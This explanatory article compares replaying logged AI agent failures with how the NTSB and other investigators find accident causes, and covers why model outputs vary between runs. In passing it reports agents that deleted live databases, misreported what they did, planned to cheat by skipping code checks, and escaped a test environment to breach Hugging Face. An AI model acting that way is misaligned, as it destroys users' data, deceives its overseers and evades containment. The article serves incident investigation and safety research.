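# Replaying AI incidents to find their causes, compared with physical accident investigation

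## What does it mean to replay an AI failure, and why compare it with a crash investigation?

Replaying an AI failure means running some or all of it again from a log. Software engineers have long debugged ordinary programs this way, and researchers now apply the method to AI incidents. An incident here is an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused harm or came close to causing it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adopts the OECD's slightly narrower definition, which covers only events that led to harm and classes near misses as hazards.

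People who write about AI incidents often look to aviation for a model. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and significant accidents in other kinds of transport. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, it formally determines the "probable causes" of these events and issues safety recommendations to prevent more of them.

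AI has no equivalent. Volunteers and researchers have set up public incident databases, partly in imitation of aviation's, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that these lack the specialist investigators who make the aviation records useful. The databases also depend on voluntary and mostly public information, which Ezell and colleagues note usually leaves out sensitive material that would help explain a failure, such as an agent's reasoning text.

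Several proposals would fill the gap. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommended an independent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents. The Aspen Policy Academy, a nonpartisan training programme, published a guide to give Utah a standard way of investigating them, which StateScoop describes in *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* In November 2026 members of the US Congress proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Lawmakers already had a prominent case in mind. In July an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) connects this incident with the founding of a new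 caucus in the House.

The NTSB cannot refly a crashed aircraft's last flight to see what happens if the crew reacts differently. An AI investigator may be able to do something like this with a model by rerunning its failure.

### An invented case

An engineer at a small online shop asks an AI agent to clean up the test data in the company's database. The agent works for 50 steps, each consisting of one action and its result. At step 12 it opens an old setup note that lists one table as test data. The note was once correct, but the shop has since moved its real customer records into that table. At step 30 the agent deletes the table, and at step 50 it reports that the test data is gone.

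The accident at this invented shop is an ordinary one. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Anthropic's Claude Code ran a command that removed the live systems of DataTalks.Club. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) studied both cases, among many others, in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. Of the 72 incidents in their collection that did real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. In those cases, the agents carried out their tasks but missed an everyday hazard, such as a database shared between testing and the live site.

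The agent's core is a language model, which consists of its *weights*, the learned numbers needed to run it. The weights stay the same throughout the run, but the *context* changes. The context is all the text and data the model has when it produces an output. By step 30, it includes the engineer's request, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the old note, and the results of the earlier steps.

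Given a context, the model's weights determine a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). Software then picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the context and repeats the process. This is called *sampling*, and it means the same model can act differently in the same situation. Suppose that at step 30 there was a 30% chance of a delete command, and that otherwise the model would have looked at the rows first and noticed real names and addresses. The shop was then somewhat unlucky, but a 30% chance is not rare.

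The model cannot delete anything by itself. The software around it, called the *harness*, supplies its tools, memory and instructions and carries out its actions. In this case the harness holds the database password and executes the command. It also assembles the context, and in a long run it may shorten or drop older material to save space. The *transcript* is the log of what the model was given, what it wrote and which tools it used. It may include a *chain of thought*, the reasoning text the model writes before it answers or acts.

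Several things could explain the lost table: the stale note, the vague request, a password that opened the live database, a harness that may have trimmed away a warning, or the model's tendency to act before checking. More than one of these explanations may be right. Ezell and colleagues treat incidents as the product of a chain, in which system factors (training, system prompt, harness) and contextual factors (the task, the tools, the available information) lead to an error in the agent's own processing. Finding out which links in that chain mattered is difficult.

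### Five kinds of replay

Writers use "replay" for quite different operations, and an investigator of the shop's accident would learn something different from each.

*Playback* means reading the log in order without running anything again. It would show that the agent opened the note at step 12, deleted the table at step 30 and later reported success. It could also correct the agent's own account, which matters because, as Wang and colleagues note, agents misreport their actions, and Replit's did. Sometimes playback reveals much more, as in a test cited by Ezell and colleagues, where an OpenAI agent's chain of thought openly contained a plan to cheat by skipping the checks on its code.

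But playback has a limit, however carefully someone reads it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a person or model labelling a finished transcript cannot tell a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. The agent read the note and then deleted the table, but it might have deleted the table anyway because the name looked like test data.

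An *exact rerun* means running the system again so that it gives the same outputs, token for token. The investigator would need a copy of the database as it stood before the run, the same harness and weights, and the same random draws. Matching outputs would be good evidence that the investigator had captured what the outcome depended on, though they would not explain the deletion. The investigator could also stop the rerun at step 29 and inspect the system at that point.

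When an agent acts on a database, a replay can match the original run in some respects and not others, so "the failure replayed" is ambiguous unless the investigator says what matched. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-ran the recorded code from 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, without calling any model. Under the settings they reconstructed, 42 runs matched the originals in printed output, database changes and final test verdict. When they ignored the printed output, 66 matched, and when they compared only the verdict, 70 did.

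*Recomputation* means feeding the logged text back through the same weights to recover the model's internal states, the numbers it computed on the way to each token. Because the text is already fixed, the investigator does not have to keep sampling until the same output recurs. In the shop's case, they could look for signs that, as the model produced the delete command, its internal states carried the information that the table held real customers. If they did, ignorance would be a poor explanation of the deletion, and if they did not, the note would look more suspicious. Methods for reading these states are imperfect, and they require the weights, which for most commercial models only the provider holds.

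*Resampling* means running the model many times from one logged point to see how often the failure recurs. The investigator restores a copy of the database to its state just before step 30, gives the model the logged context, and lets it continue 1,000 times. From that point on, the failure is common if the model deletes the table in 300 of those runs, and a fluke if it does so in only two. The investigator can also compare starting points. A deletion rate of 5% from just before the note and 30% from just after it would suggest that something at step 12 made deletion more likely.

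A few runs are not enough for this. Wang and colleagues calculate that if 15 runs produce no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 20%, and that after 30 runs without harm it could still be about 11% (these are upper limits at 95% confidence).

A *counterfactual rerun* is resampling after one thing has been changed, to see whether the failure rate changes. Here the investigator would delete the one wrong line from the setup note and leave everything else alone. The quantity of interest is a difference between two probabilities:

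effect of the line = P(deletion with the line) − P(deletion without it)

If the rates were 30% and 2%, the line would account for 28 percentage points in that situation. The investigator could then put the line back and either remove the live password or reword the request instead.

Wang and colleagues did something close to this for the Replit incident. They had no access to the company's logs, so they built a copy of the situation from public reports, in which the software tests used the live database. They also built a second copy in which the tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the live rows in about half of the sessions in the first copy, but the rows survived in all 15 sessions in the second. This supports the reported explanation that test work and the live site shared a database. However, the experiment used a reconstruction and newer models, so it cannot show what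 happened in the original run.

An investigator can also change what the agent did, instead of what it saw. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restore a failed run to the moment before a chosen step, substitute a different action, and let the same agent continue. They do this five times, and five more times with the original action as what they call a placebo. The placebo is needed because agents sometimes recover on a second try without help, and a useless correction would otherwise get the credit.

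### The argument that replay is an advantage

In its strongest form, the claim is that AI failures should be easier to explain than crashes because investigators can replay them. After a crash, investigators can test the parts, study the recordings and reconstruct the flight in a simulator, but they can't observe the accident again, and it is hard to tell from a single accident whether the outcome was likely or rare. With an AI model, they can recreate the same situation thousands of times, measure how often the model fails, then change one detail and measure again. If they have the weights, they can also examine the computation behind the step that led to the failure, which nobody can do with a pilot.

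Parts of this argument are several years old. In "AI is easy to control", Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that AIs make far better experimental subjects than people do, because a researcher can restore an AI to its original state after each trial and run another without interference between the two. Byrnes (2023) replied to the essay in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Belrose and Pope were discussing whether humans could keep AI under control, and they had laboratory research in mind. An experimenter's job is easier than an accident investigator's, because the experimenter chooses the model and the situation in advance, while the investigator has to recover both afterwards.

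By 2026 researchers were applying the idea directly to failures. Canale and Soulis use replay to judge a diagnosis, which they count as right "exactly when the correction makes the agent succeed". They asked 13 leading models to diagnose 62 failures that recurred reliably. The best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51 percentage points over the placebo, but for five of the failures no model's correction worked. The tests ran in a simulated back office, which Canale and Soulis had designed so that they could restore any earlier state and verify it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp conclude from the same idea that anyone who blames an agent's failure on something in its history should support the claim with an intervention that somebody has actually run, or with a method validated against such interventions.

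### What the argument takes for granted

For the shop's investigator to enjoy this advantage, four conditions have to hold.

There must be a sufficient log. If the harness saved only the agent's closing message, there is no step 30 to go back to.

The investigator also needs the model's complete context. A log can list every command and still omit some of the exact text the model was given, such as the system prompt, a remembered fact from an earlier session, or the setup note as it was worded that day.

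A replay requires the original model to be unchanged and still available. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, list hidden routing between models and provider updates among the things that make an AI system's behaviour hard to reproduce. They also stress that investigators have different levels of access. The shop would typically have its own logs and prompts but not the weights, the provider would have the weights, and an outside regulator might see only inputs and outputs.

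The investigator must also be able to draw a valid conclusion about the cause from the reruns. Suppose the deletions stop when the investigator corrects the note, and also when the investigator removes the live password. Both results are sound, but they don't settle which of the two was *the* cause. Canale and Soulis acknowledge a related gap in their own method, which gives credit for a correction that works, whether or not it targets the earliest cause of the failure.

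## How do accident investigators find causes when they cannot rerun the accident?

Accident investigators compare independent records of the same event, rule out explanations one by one, and test parts of the accident on similar equipment or in simulators. Some of these tests resemble the resampling and counterfactual reruns described above, but investigators have to use a stand-in, such as another helicopter or a computer model of the flight.

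The NTSB used all of these methods to investigate the collision between a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet, on the night of January 29, 2025. The aircraft collided over the Potomac River about half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. A year later, the NTSB's Board approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, according to the agency's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

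The jet was approaching runway 1 when the tower controller asked its crew to circle to runway 33 instead. The approach to runway 33 passes over a helicopter route, which the Black Hawk was following down the river. The controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. Their instructor pilot replied twice that they had it in sight and asked for visual separation, which made the helicopter crew responsible for keeping clear of the jet by eye.

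### Collecting the evidence

After a major accident, the NTSB sends a "Go Team" of specialists, who take turns being on call around the clock. A senior investigator leads the team, and each specialist runs a working group on one subject, such as engines, air traffic control, weather or human performance. A big investigation can involve more than 100 technical specialists, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*.

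The NTSB has only about 400 employees, so it borrows expertise from outside organisations, which it calls parties. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and runs air traffic control, is always a party by law. The NTSB chooses the others, and none of them may send lawyers. The lead investigator's slides on the Washington collision (Banning (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*) list 13 parties, including the Army, the airline, the helicopter's manufacturer and the pilots' and controllers' unions.

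The parties have a stake in the outcome, so the NTSB separates fact-finding from analysis. Parties help gather evidence and check the factual reports, which the NTSB then places in a public docket. They can also submit proposed findings to the docket, but they take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report. In this case the Board placed much of the responsibility on two of the parties, the FAA and the Army. An investigation of an AI failure would probably need a similar arrangement, since the people who know most about a model usually work for its provider.

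Navy salvage crews lifted the wreckage out of the shallow river under the NTSB's supervision and took it to a secured hangar. They recovered about 90% of both aircraft. Investigators found a two-foot piece of the helicopter's tail rotor blade embedded in the jet's rear fuselage, and fibres in the jet's left wing that were consistent with the helicopter's main rotor. They used evidence like this to work out that the main rotor had hit the underside of the left wing.

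The flight recorders covered the minutes before that. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the jet's cockpit sound recorder and flight data recorder both survived. The helicopter's combined recorder also survived, but it was not designed to record position or time. It should have logged each press of the radio's transmit switch, but those data were missing, and one altitude channel was mislabeled. Investigators aligned the timelines of the two flights by matching the moment of impact on the helicopter's recorder with the same moment on the jet's.

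Investigators needed more than one recording to distinguish what the controller said from what the helicopter crew heard. According to the NTSB chairwoman's testimony to Congress (Homendy (2026), *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*), the controller described the jet as "circling" to runway 33, but the radio reception was poor, and that word does not appear on the helicopter's cockpit recording. About 20 seconds before the impact, the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds at that moment, which blocked the words "pass behind that". An investigator with only the tower's side of the conversation might have concluded that the crew had heard a clear instruction and disregarded it.

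The pilots had died, but investigators could interview the controllers. The one handling both aircraft was working the airplane and helicopter positions at the same time. He told investigators that he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the accident, until some helicopters left. Traffic records supported his account, showing a peak of 10 aircraft at about that time. They also showed 12 aircraft on his frequency 90 seconds before the collision, so investigators inferred that he had probably become overwhelmed again.

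They also interviewed other Army pilots, most of whom wrongly believed that staying at or below the route's published altitudes would keep them clear of airliners. The NTSB held three days of public hearings with more than 32 hours of testimony, as CBS 58's *Helicopter just barely made contact with jet’s wing* reports.

### Ruling out explanations and testing the rest

Much of the investigators' work was eliminating possible causes. They found no evidence that illness, fatigue, mechanical failure or bad weather had played a part, and all of the pilots and controllers had the required qualifications. A staff shortage also didn't explain why one person was doing two jobs. The tower was below its target number of controllers, but enough people were on duty that night to split the positions, and the supervisor had chosen not to.

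Investigators needed experiments to explain why the helicopter was flying too high. The collision happened at 278 feet above sea level, above the limit for the helicopter's route. The crew might have ignored the limit, or their instruments might have misled them. Investigators could not test the two barometric altimeters (which work out altitude from air pressure) because the crash had damaged them too badly. But they found a clue in the flight data, where the altitude based on air pressure was about 100 feet lower than the altitude measured by radar.

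Pilots flew three helicopters similar to the one that crashed on a regular mission, with cameras on their chests filming the instruments. All three barometric altimeters read low. The Army then added up the errors the specifications permit. On the day of the test, these were 20 to 45 feet for the instrument itself, 50 feet for disturbed air around a helicopter with the crashed helicopter's external fittings, and 36 feet for temperature. An altimeter could therefore pass every check and still read 100 feet too low. The NTSB concluded that the Army had not made sure its pilots knew this.

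This reasoning is strong, although nobody tested the original instruments in working order. It depends on the three other helicopters being like the one that crashed, and the matching error in the crashed helicopter's own data is good evidence that they were.

### Partial replays of a flight

Investigators also reconstructed what each crew could have seen. They scanned the cockpits of similar aircraft with lasers, calculated where the other aircraft would have appeared in the windows, and recreated the views in Microsoft Flight Simulator. For most of the approach the helicopter would have been a tiny object against the city's lights, and it became apparent from the jet's cockpit only about a second before the collision. According to Banning's slides, the images had weaknesses. Some landmarks were unrealistically bright, and the jet's exterior lights did not work in the simulator, so the team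 substituted a Boeing 737.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory came much closer to rerunning the accident by simulating the encounter with different versions of the collision warning equipment. The jet's system can tell pilots to climb or descend, but it is designed not to do so close to the ground. The laboratory ran at least 100 simulations for each version, varying the errors in the position data. It counted near misses, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Letting the existing system issue commands down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near miss by more than 65%, and a newer system with the same limit cut it by more than 90%.

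Those are differences between probabilities, as in the invented shop's case. The simulated pilots always obeyed a command five seconds after receiving it, so the result is good evidence about the equipment but much weaker evidence about what two busy pilots would have done in the dark.

To learn about the pilots, investigators put two of the airline's crews in a simulator and asked them to rate their workload from 1 to 10 on the approach to runway 33. When the crews heard that night's radio traffic, they paid attention to airplanes using runway 1, not to helicopters. In a later run, the simulator gave them the same kind of traffic alert the real crew had received, and one captain said he had looked right because of what he knew about the accident, which the real captain could not have known. Belrose and Pope's point about restoring an AI to its original state applies here, since investigators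 cannot make a pilot forget the accident.

The best-known replay of this kind followed the ditching of US Airways flight 1549. In January 2009 the aircraft hit a flock of geese after taking off from LaGuardia Airport in New York, lost almost all thrust in both engines, and came down on the Hudson River. According to the NTSB's report, pilots used an Airbus simulator, set to match the weather, weight and flight path, to test whether the captain could have reached a runway instead. They flew 20 attempts from just before the loss of thrust, and investigators discarded five because of bad data or malfunctions.

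| Attempt | Valid runs | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate turn to LaGuardia runway 13 | 7 | 5 |
| Immediate turn to LaGuardia runway 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Immediate turn to Teterboro runway 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Turn to LaGuardia runway 13 after 35 seconds | 1 | 0 |

The immediate turns succeeded in 8 of 15 runs, but those pilots already knew that the engines would fail and how they would respond. The 35-second delay represented the time a real crew would need to understand the situation and decide what to do. With that delay, the landing failed, and the NTSB concluded that the river had offered the best chance of survival.

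One run is very weak evidence. Two of the seven immediate turns to the same runway had also failed, so a single failure would not have been surprising even if the delay made no difference. The conclusion is still convincing because an aircraft without thrust keeps losing height, and every second spent flying away from the runway makes the glide back longer.

The simulator sessions were more informative about the landing on the water. Airbus had obtained certification for ditching by assuming a very shallow descent, and pilots in the simulator aimed for half a degree. In 11 of 12 valid runs they came down at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees, and the real flight had come down at 3.4. The one exception was an Airbus test pilot who used a special technique. Since nearly everyone else missed the target too, it would be hard to blame the captain for missing it.

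### How the NTSB decides on a probable cause

NTSB staff draft the report, and the Board's five members vote on the probable cause and the recommendations (NTSB, 2024). The Board named several causes of the Washington collision. It found that the FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, had failed to review it regularly, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. It also found that the air traffic system relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other. The other causes were the helicopter crew's ineffective visual separation, the tower team's workload and loss of awareness, and the Army's failure to explain altimeter errors. The Board separately listed contributing factors, including the limits of the warning systems and an unsustainable rate of arrivals at the airport.

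The evidence for the first cause came from years of data on close encounters, warnings by air traffic staff, and route reviews that should have taken place but did not, rather than from reconstructing the flight. A perfect replay of the last three minutes would have shown two aircraft on converging paths and a crew that misjudged what it saw, but not that the FAA had ample reason to expect this.

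### Does it help to reproduce the failure?

Three accidents involving software give different answers.

Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by the Canadian company AECL, gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed what happened in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault. They suspected a switch that sensed the position of a turntable inside the machine, so they wired the machine to produce the errors they assumed had occurred. This uncovered some real weaknesses, which they fixed. AECL then claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude, although it admitted it could not be sure of the cause.

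A few months later a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed burns after treatment. AECL told the hospital that its machine could not have caused them. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had believed this partly because of the claimed improvement.

In March 1986 a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, gave a patient an overdose and displayed the message "Malfunction 54". Engineers from AECL, the manufacturer, tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the message. The hospital put the machine back into service on April 7. On April 11 it overdosed a second patient, and both men later died.

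This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, investigated with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. Leveson and Turner report that the two of them got the message to appear after a great deal of effort, and that it depended on typing speed. The operator had entered "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor up, changed it to "e" for electrons, and carried on quickly, as an experienced typist would. When an AECL engineer said he couldn't reproduce the fault, Hager told him to type faster, and the fault appeared. AECL measured a dose of 25,000 rads, compared with around 200 in a normal treatment.

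Once the engineers could reproduce the fault, they could explain it. One part of the program read the treatment mode and then spent about eight seconds setting magnets. If the operator corrected the mode during that time, this part did not detect the change, but another part moved the turntable to its new position. The machine could then be set up partly for X-rays and partly for electrons. X-ray treatment uses about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment, and that current is safe only with the right equipment in the beam's path.

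Reproducing the fault at Tyler identified the trigger and ended AECL's claim that an overdose was impossible. Earlier failures to reproduce it had done harm because people treated them as evidence that the machine was safe. An AI investigator could easily make the same mistake by closing a case after a few reruns that don't reproduce the failure.

By contrast, Australian investigators never fully explained what happened on Qantas flight 72. On October 7, 2008, the Airbus A330 suddenly pitched down off Western Australia, throwing almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. A unit that measures the aircraft's speed and angle through the air had sent bursts of false values to the flight control computers. FlightGlobal reports that investigators even considered a cosmic particle as the cause, but extensive testing did not reveal where the fault had come from.

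The investigators could still explain why bad data from one unit had made the aircraft dive. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* identifies a design limitation in the algorithm that the flight control computers used to process the angle readings. Airbus's reviews and simulations had not caught it, and nobody had seen the sensor unit fail in this way before. According to Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive*, this was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on these types of aircraft, and Airbus redesigned the algorithm. The redesign made the aircraft tolerate the false data, and it did not require knowing what had set that data off.

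In the third accident, investigators could find the fault from the log alone. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) covers the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car struck in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she crossed the road away from a crosswalk. Fortune (2019) reports that the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then changed its classification several times. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the software treated her as a new object after each change and dropped the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path.

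Investigators could learn this from playback alone because the system had logged its intermediate outputs. Uber also told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019)). This supports the view that the crash was avoidable with the information the sensors had. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because Uber had made extensive changes at once and the result does not isolate the effect of any one. Uber was also vouching for its own product, on a scene its engineers already knew.

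### The trouble with "root cause"

Some proposals for an AI incident agency, including CSET's, would task it with finding root causes. Leveson and Turner's study gives reasons for caution. They accept that the programming error at Tyler was real and dangerous, but argue that looking for individual bugs is the wrong way to make a system safe, because almost any complex software will do something unexpected under some conditions. The Therac-25's designers had left the patient's safety largely to the software.

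We can check this argument against an older machine, the Therac-20, which had the same bug. A physicist in Chicago noticed that fuses blew whenever new students practised on it, and traced this to their unusual ways of editing the settings. The bug was only a nuisance there because independent hardware circuits stopped the beam. Either correcting the program or adding such circuits would have prevented the overdoses at Tyler. It is not very useful to ask whether the bug or the missing circuits were the root cause, but adding circuits has the clear advantage of also protecting patients from bugs that nobody has found yet. In January 1987, nine months after Hager's discovery, another patient in Yakima received an overdose, which investigators again attributed to the software.

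Other conditions at Tyler also contributed to the accidents. The manual did not explain "Malfunction 54". The machine stopped so often for harmless reasons that operators had learned to press a key and continue. During the first accident, the video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so the operator neither saw nor heard that her patient was in pain, and she triggered the beam a second time. None of these conditions would have injured anyone without the others, but the hospital or AECL could have fixed each of them.

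The main argument for reporting contributing factors is that an investigation exists to prevent the next accident, and every factor is a possible place to intervene. The NTSB's report on the Washington collision draws on a tradition in safety research which holds that accidents in well-defended systems rarely come from one person's mistake alone. In this view, they happen when someone's action combines with hazards that an organisation has left in place, sometimes for years.

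The approach has drawbacks, though. The Board mostly did not estimate how much each of its 74 findings mattered, so a reader cannot tell how much less likely the collision would have been with two controllers instead of one, or with a better radio. The Board also had to use judgement to separate causes from contributing factors. It classed the tower team's workload as a cause and the arrival rate that strained the tower as a contributing factor, and it is not obvious what evidence could show whether this was right.

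AI investigators might do better with factors they can switch on and off, such as a line in a note or a tool's permissions, but not with a company's habits. For example, a rerun can't show what would have happened if the invented shop had reviewed its agent's passwords every month.

### Where the aviation model falls short

Accident investigations are slow. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives 12 to 24 months as the general aim, and Wood (2026), in *NTSB Final Report*, notes that international guidance recommends a final report within 12 months where possible. The Board adopted its report on the Washington collision in just under 12 months. The Qantas 72 investigation took three years and two months, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008*. An AI provider may have replaced a model several times in that period. But investigators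 can issue recommendations before they finish. Less than six weeks after the Washington collision, the NTSB issued two urgent recommendations about the helicopter route, and three days later the FAA removed the dangerous section from its charts.

In other cases no official report appears. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, so only partial information exists about how AECL developed and checked its software. US hospitals had no legal duty to report such injuries at the time. The physicist at Tyler says that when he asked AECL about other overdoses, its staff told him they knew of none. But AECL had investigated the one in Hamilton months earlier. Hospitals learned about the problem mostly by talking to each other. Voluntary reporting of AI incidents leaves the public in a similar position.

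The NTSB's powers are also limited. It does not investigate crimes, so the police or the FBI take the lead if an event turns out to be deliberate. As Airways notes, the NTSB also cannot order the FAA, an airline or a manufacturer to adopt a recommendation. Before the Washington collision, it had recommended equipment that shows pilots the position data other aircraft broadcast, but neither aircraft had it built in. The jet's crew received a warning 19 seconds before the impact. In the NTSB's simulation, such a display would have warned them 59 seconds before. The NTSB found that the FAA's failure to implement the agency's earlier recommendations was one of the factors that contributed to the accident.

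## Can a logged model failure be rerun exactly?

A logged model failure can sometimes be rerun exactly, but usually only if whoever runs the model prepared for it before the failure. An agent's run mixes many model calls with actions on databases, websites and other outside systems, and any of these can turn out differently the second time. Even a single model call can be hard to repeat exactly.

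### Why the same input can give different outputs

The obvious source of variation between runs is the random draw that picks each token. An investigator can reuse the original *seed*, the number from which the computer generates its random draws, and should then get the same draws. The investigator can also set the *temperature*, which controls how much chance affects the choice of tokens, to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token.

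At temperature zero, a model should in principle always give the same output for the same input. In practice it often doesn't, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model does a huge number of additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives an example of eight numbers that can have 102 different sums, depending on the order.

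Rounding alone cannot explain the variation, because a chip that adds the same numbers in the same order gets the same result. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the type of chip used for AI, and the results were identical. The lab argues that it is mostly wrong to blame the variation, as many people do, on GPUs adding up the results of parallel calculations in whatever order they finish.

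The order of the additions depends on how many other people are using the server. Servers save time by processing several users' requests together in a *batch*. When the batch is large, each of the chip's cores can compute a complete sum for one request. Doing the same with a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each long sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. The rounding in the shop's request therefore depends on how busy the server is at that moment, which the shop can't see or control.

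These differences are tiny, and they affect the text only when two tokens are nearly tied. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) traces one such case. At the 280th step of an output, one token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed its ranking with a competing token, and the text was different from then on. The model was processing only one request, so batching could not be the cause. The variation came from a standard routine on that type of chip, and it stopped when the researchers disabled the routine. Batch size is therefore not the only cause of variation, though it may be the main one, as Thinking Machines Lab argues.

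### The Thinking Machines experiment

The lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large model with publicly available weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and the model wrote 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

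Next, the lab replaced the routines whose order of addition depended on the batch. The new versions, which it calls *batch-invariant*, always add in the same order. All 1,000 texts were then identical, which is strong evidence that batching had caused the variation in this experiment.

The fix made the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, the ordinary software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42.

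At temperature zero, the software picks "New York City" only when rounding happens to put those words first, so how often they appear depends partly on the server's load during the test. The eight "New York City" answers therefore shouldn't be read as a 0.8% tendency of the model. To estimate how likely a failure was, an investigator should resample at the original run's temperature, not at zero.

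Changes in a server's load or in how it batches requests can alter a model's answers and actions. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only the load on a server changed a model's answer to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems. In a test by Qi and colleagues, a change in the batch altered the model's tool call (its command to a tool) in 2 of 188 cases. These rates are low, but an agent makes many calls, and one different call may be enough to cause or avoid an accident.

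### How far deterministic modes have spread

Less than two weeks after the Thinking Machines experiment, the developers of SGLang, a popular open-source program for running models on servers, added a deterministic mode based on the same idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the mode is about 34% slower on average. In one test, 50 trials in the normal mode gave 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode gave one. The mode also works above temperature zero, because it derives the random draws from a seed attached to each request, so the same input and seed give the same output.

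vLLM, the other widely used program of this kind, has a similar mode. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* originally listed only NVIDIA's H- and B-series chips as suitable hardware. The current vLLM documentation adds older NVIDIA chips as well as some from AMD and Intel, and the tested models now include large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It still labels the feature a beta.

By late 2026, anyone who runs an open-weight model on common hardware can probably get deterministic outputs, but few operators have a reason to accept slower output in everyday use. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* and vLLM's instructions show that the mode is off by default in both programs, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging. The slowdown can also be much larger than in the early tests. On servers with four GPUs, Xin and colleagues found that each output token took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long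 as normal with SGLang's mode, and 2.8 to 10.3 times as long with vLLM's.

Researchers are reducing the extra computing time that exact reruns require. Xin and colleagues' own system, Detent, finds and freezes the few batch-dependent settings that determine which routine runs. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token. Other systems control the batch and leave the routines unchanged. Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *CoRun* that most ordinary routines give a token the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch has the same shape, so they pad the batches to keep the shape fixed. BlockLock also fixes the shape, and one version of it added less than 1% to the time of ordinary batching in PyTorch, a standard AI programming library. Its guarantee holds only while the batch size stays the same, but an operator could use it just for requests that might need investigating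 later, such as those from agents with access to live data.

A deterministic mode helps much less if an operator turns it on only after an incident. Every rerun will then give the same output, but it may not be the output from the original run. In the Feynman experiment, the ordinary server produced 80 different texts, and a deterministic server will produce the same one whichever of the 80 is in the investigator's log.

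If the mode was on from the beginning, though, investigators can also use it to check the log. Suppose the shop's investigator reruns step 30 and the agent inspects the table instead of deleting it. On an ordinary server, the log might be missing part of the context, or rounding or sampling might have gone differently. On a deterministic server with the same seed, only a difference in the input, model, software or hardware could explain the mismatch, so the investigator would know to look for one.

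Rounding also affects recomputation. A model writes one token at a time, but it can read a finished transcript in large blocks, which groups the additions differently. In Xin and colleagues' tests, recomputing with ordinary software reproduced between 1% and 48% of the tokens' probabilities to the last bit, while Detent reproduced all of them. The recovered numbers are therefore close to the originals but usually not identical. Differences this small should rarely matter to someone looking for signs that the model represented the customers in the table as real.

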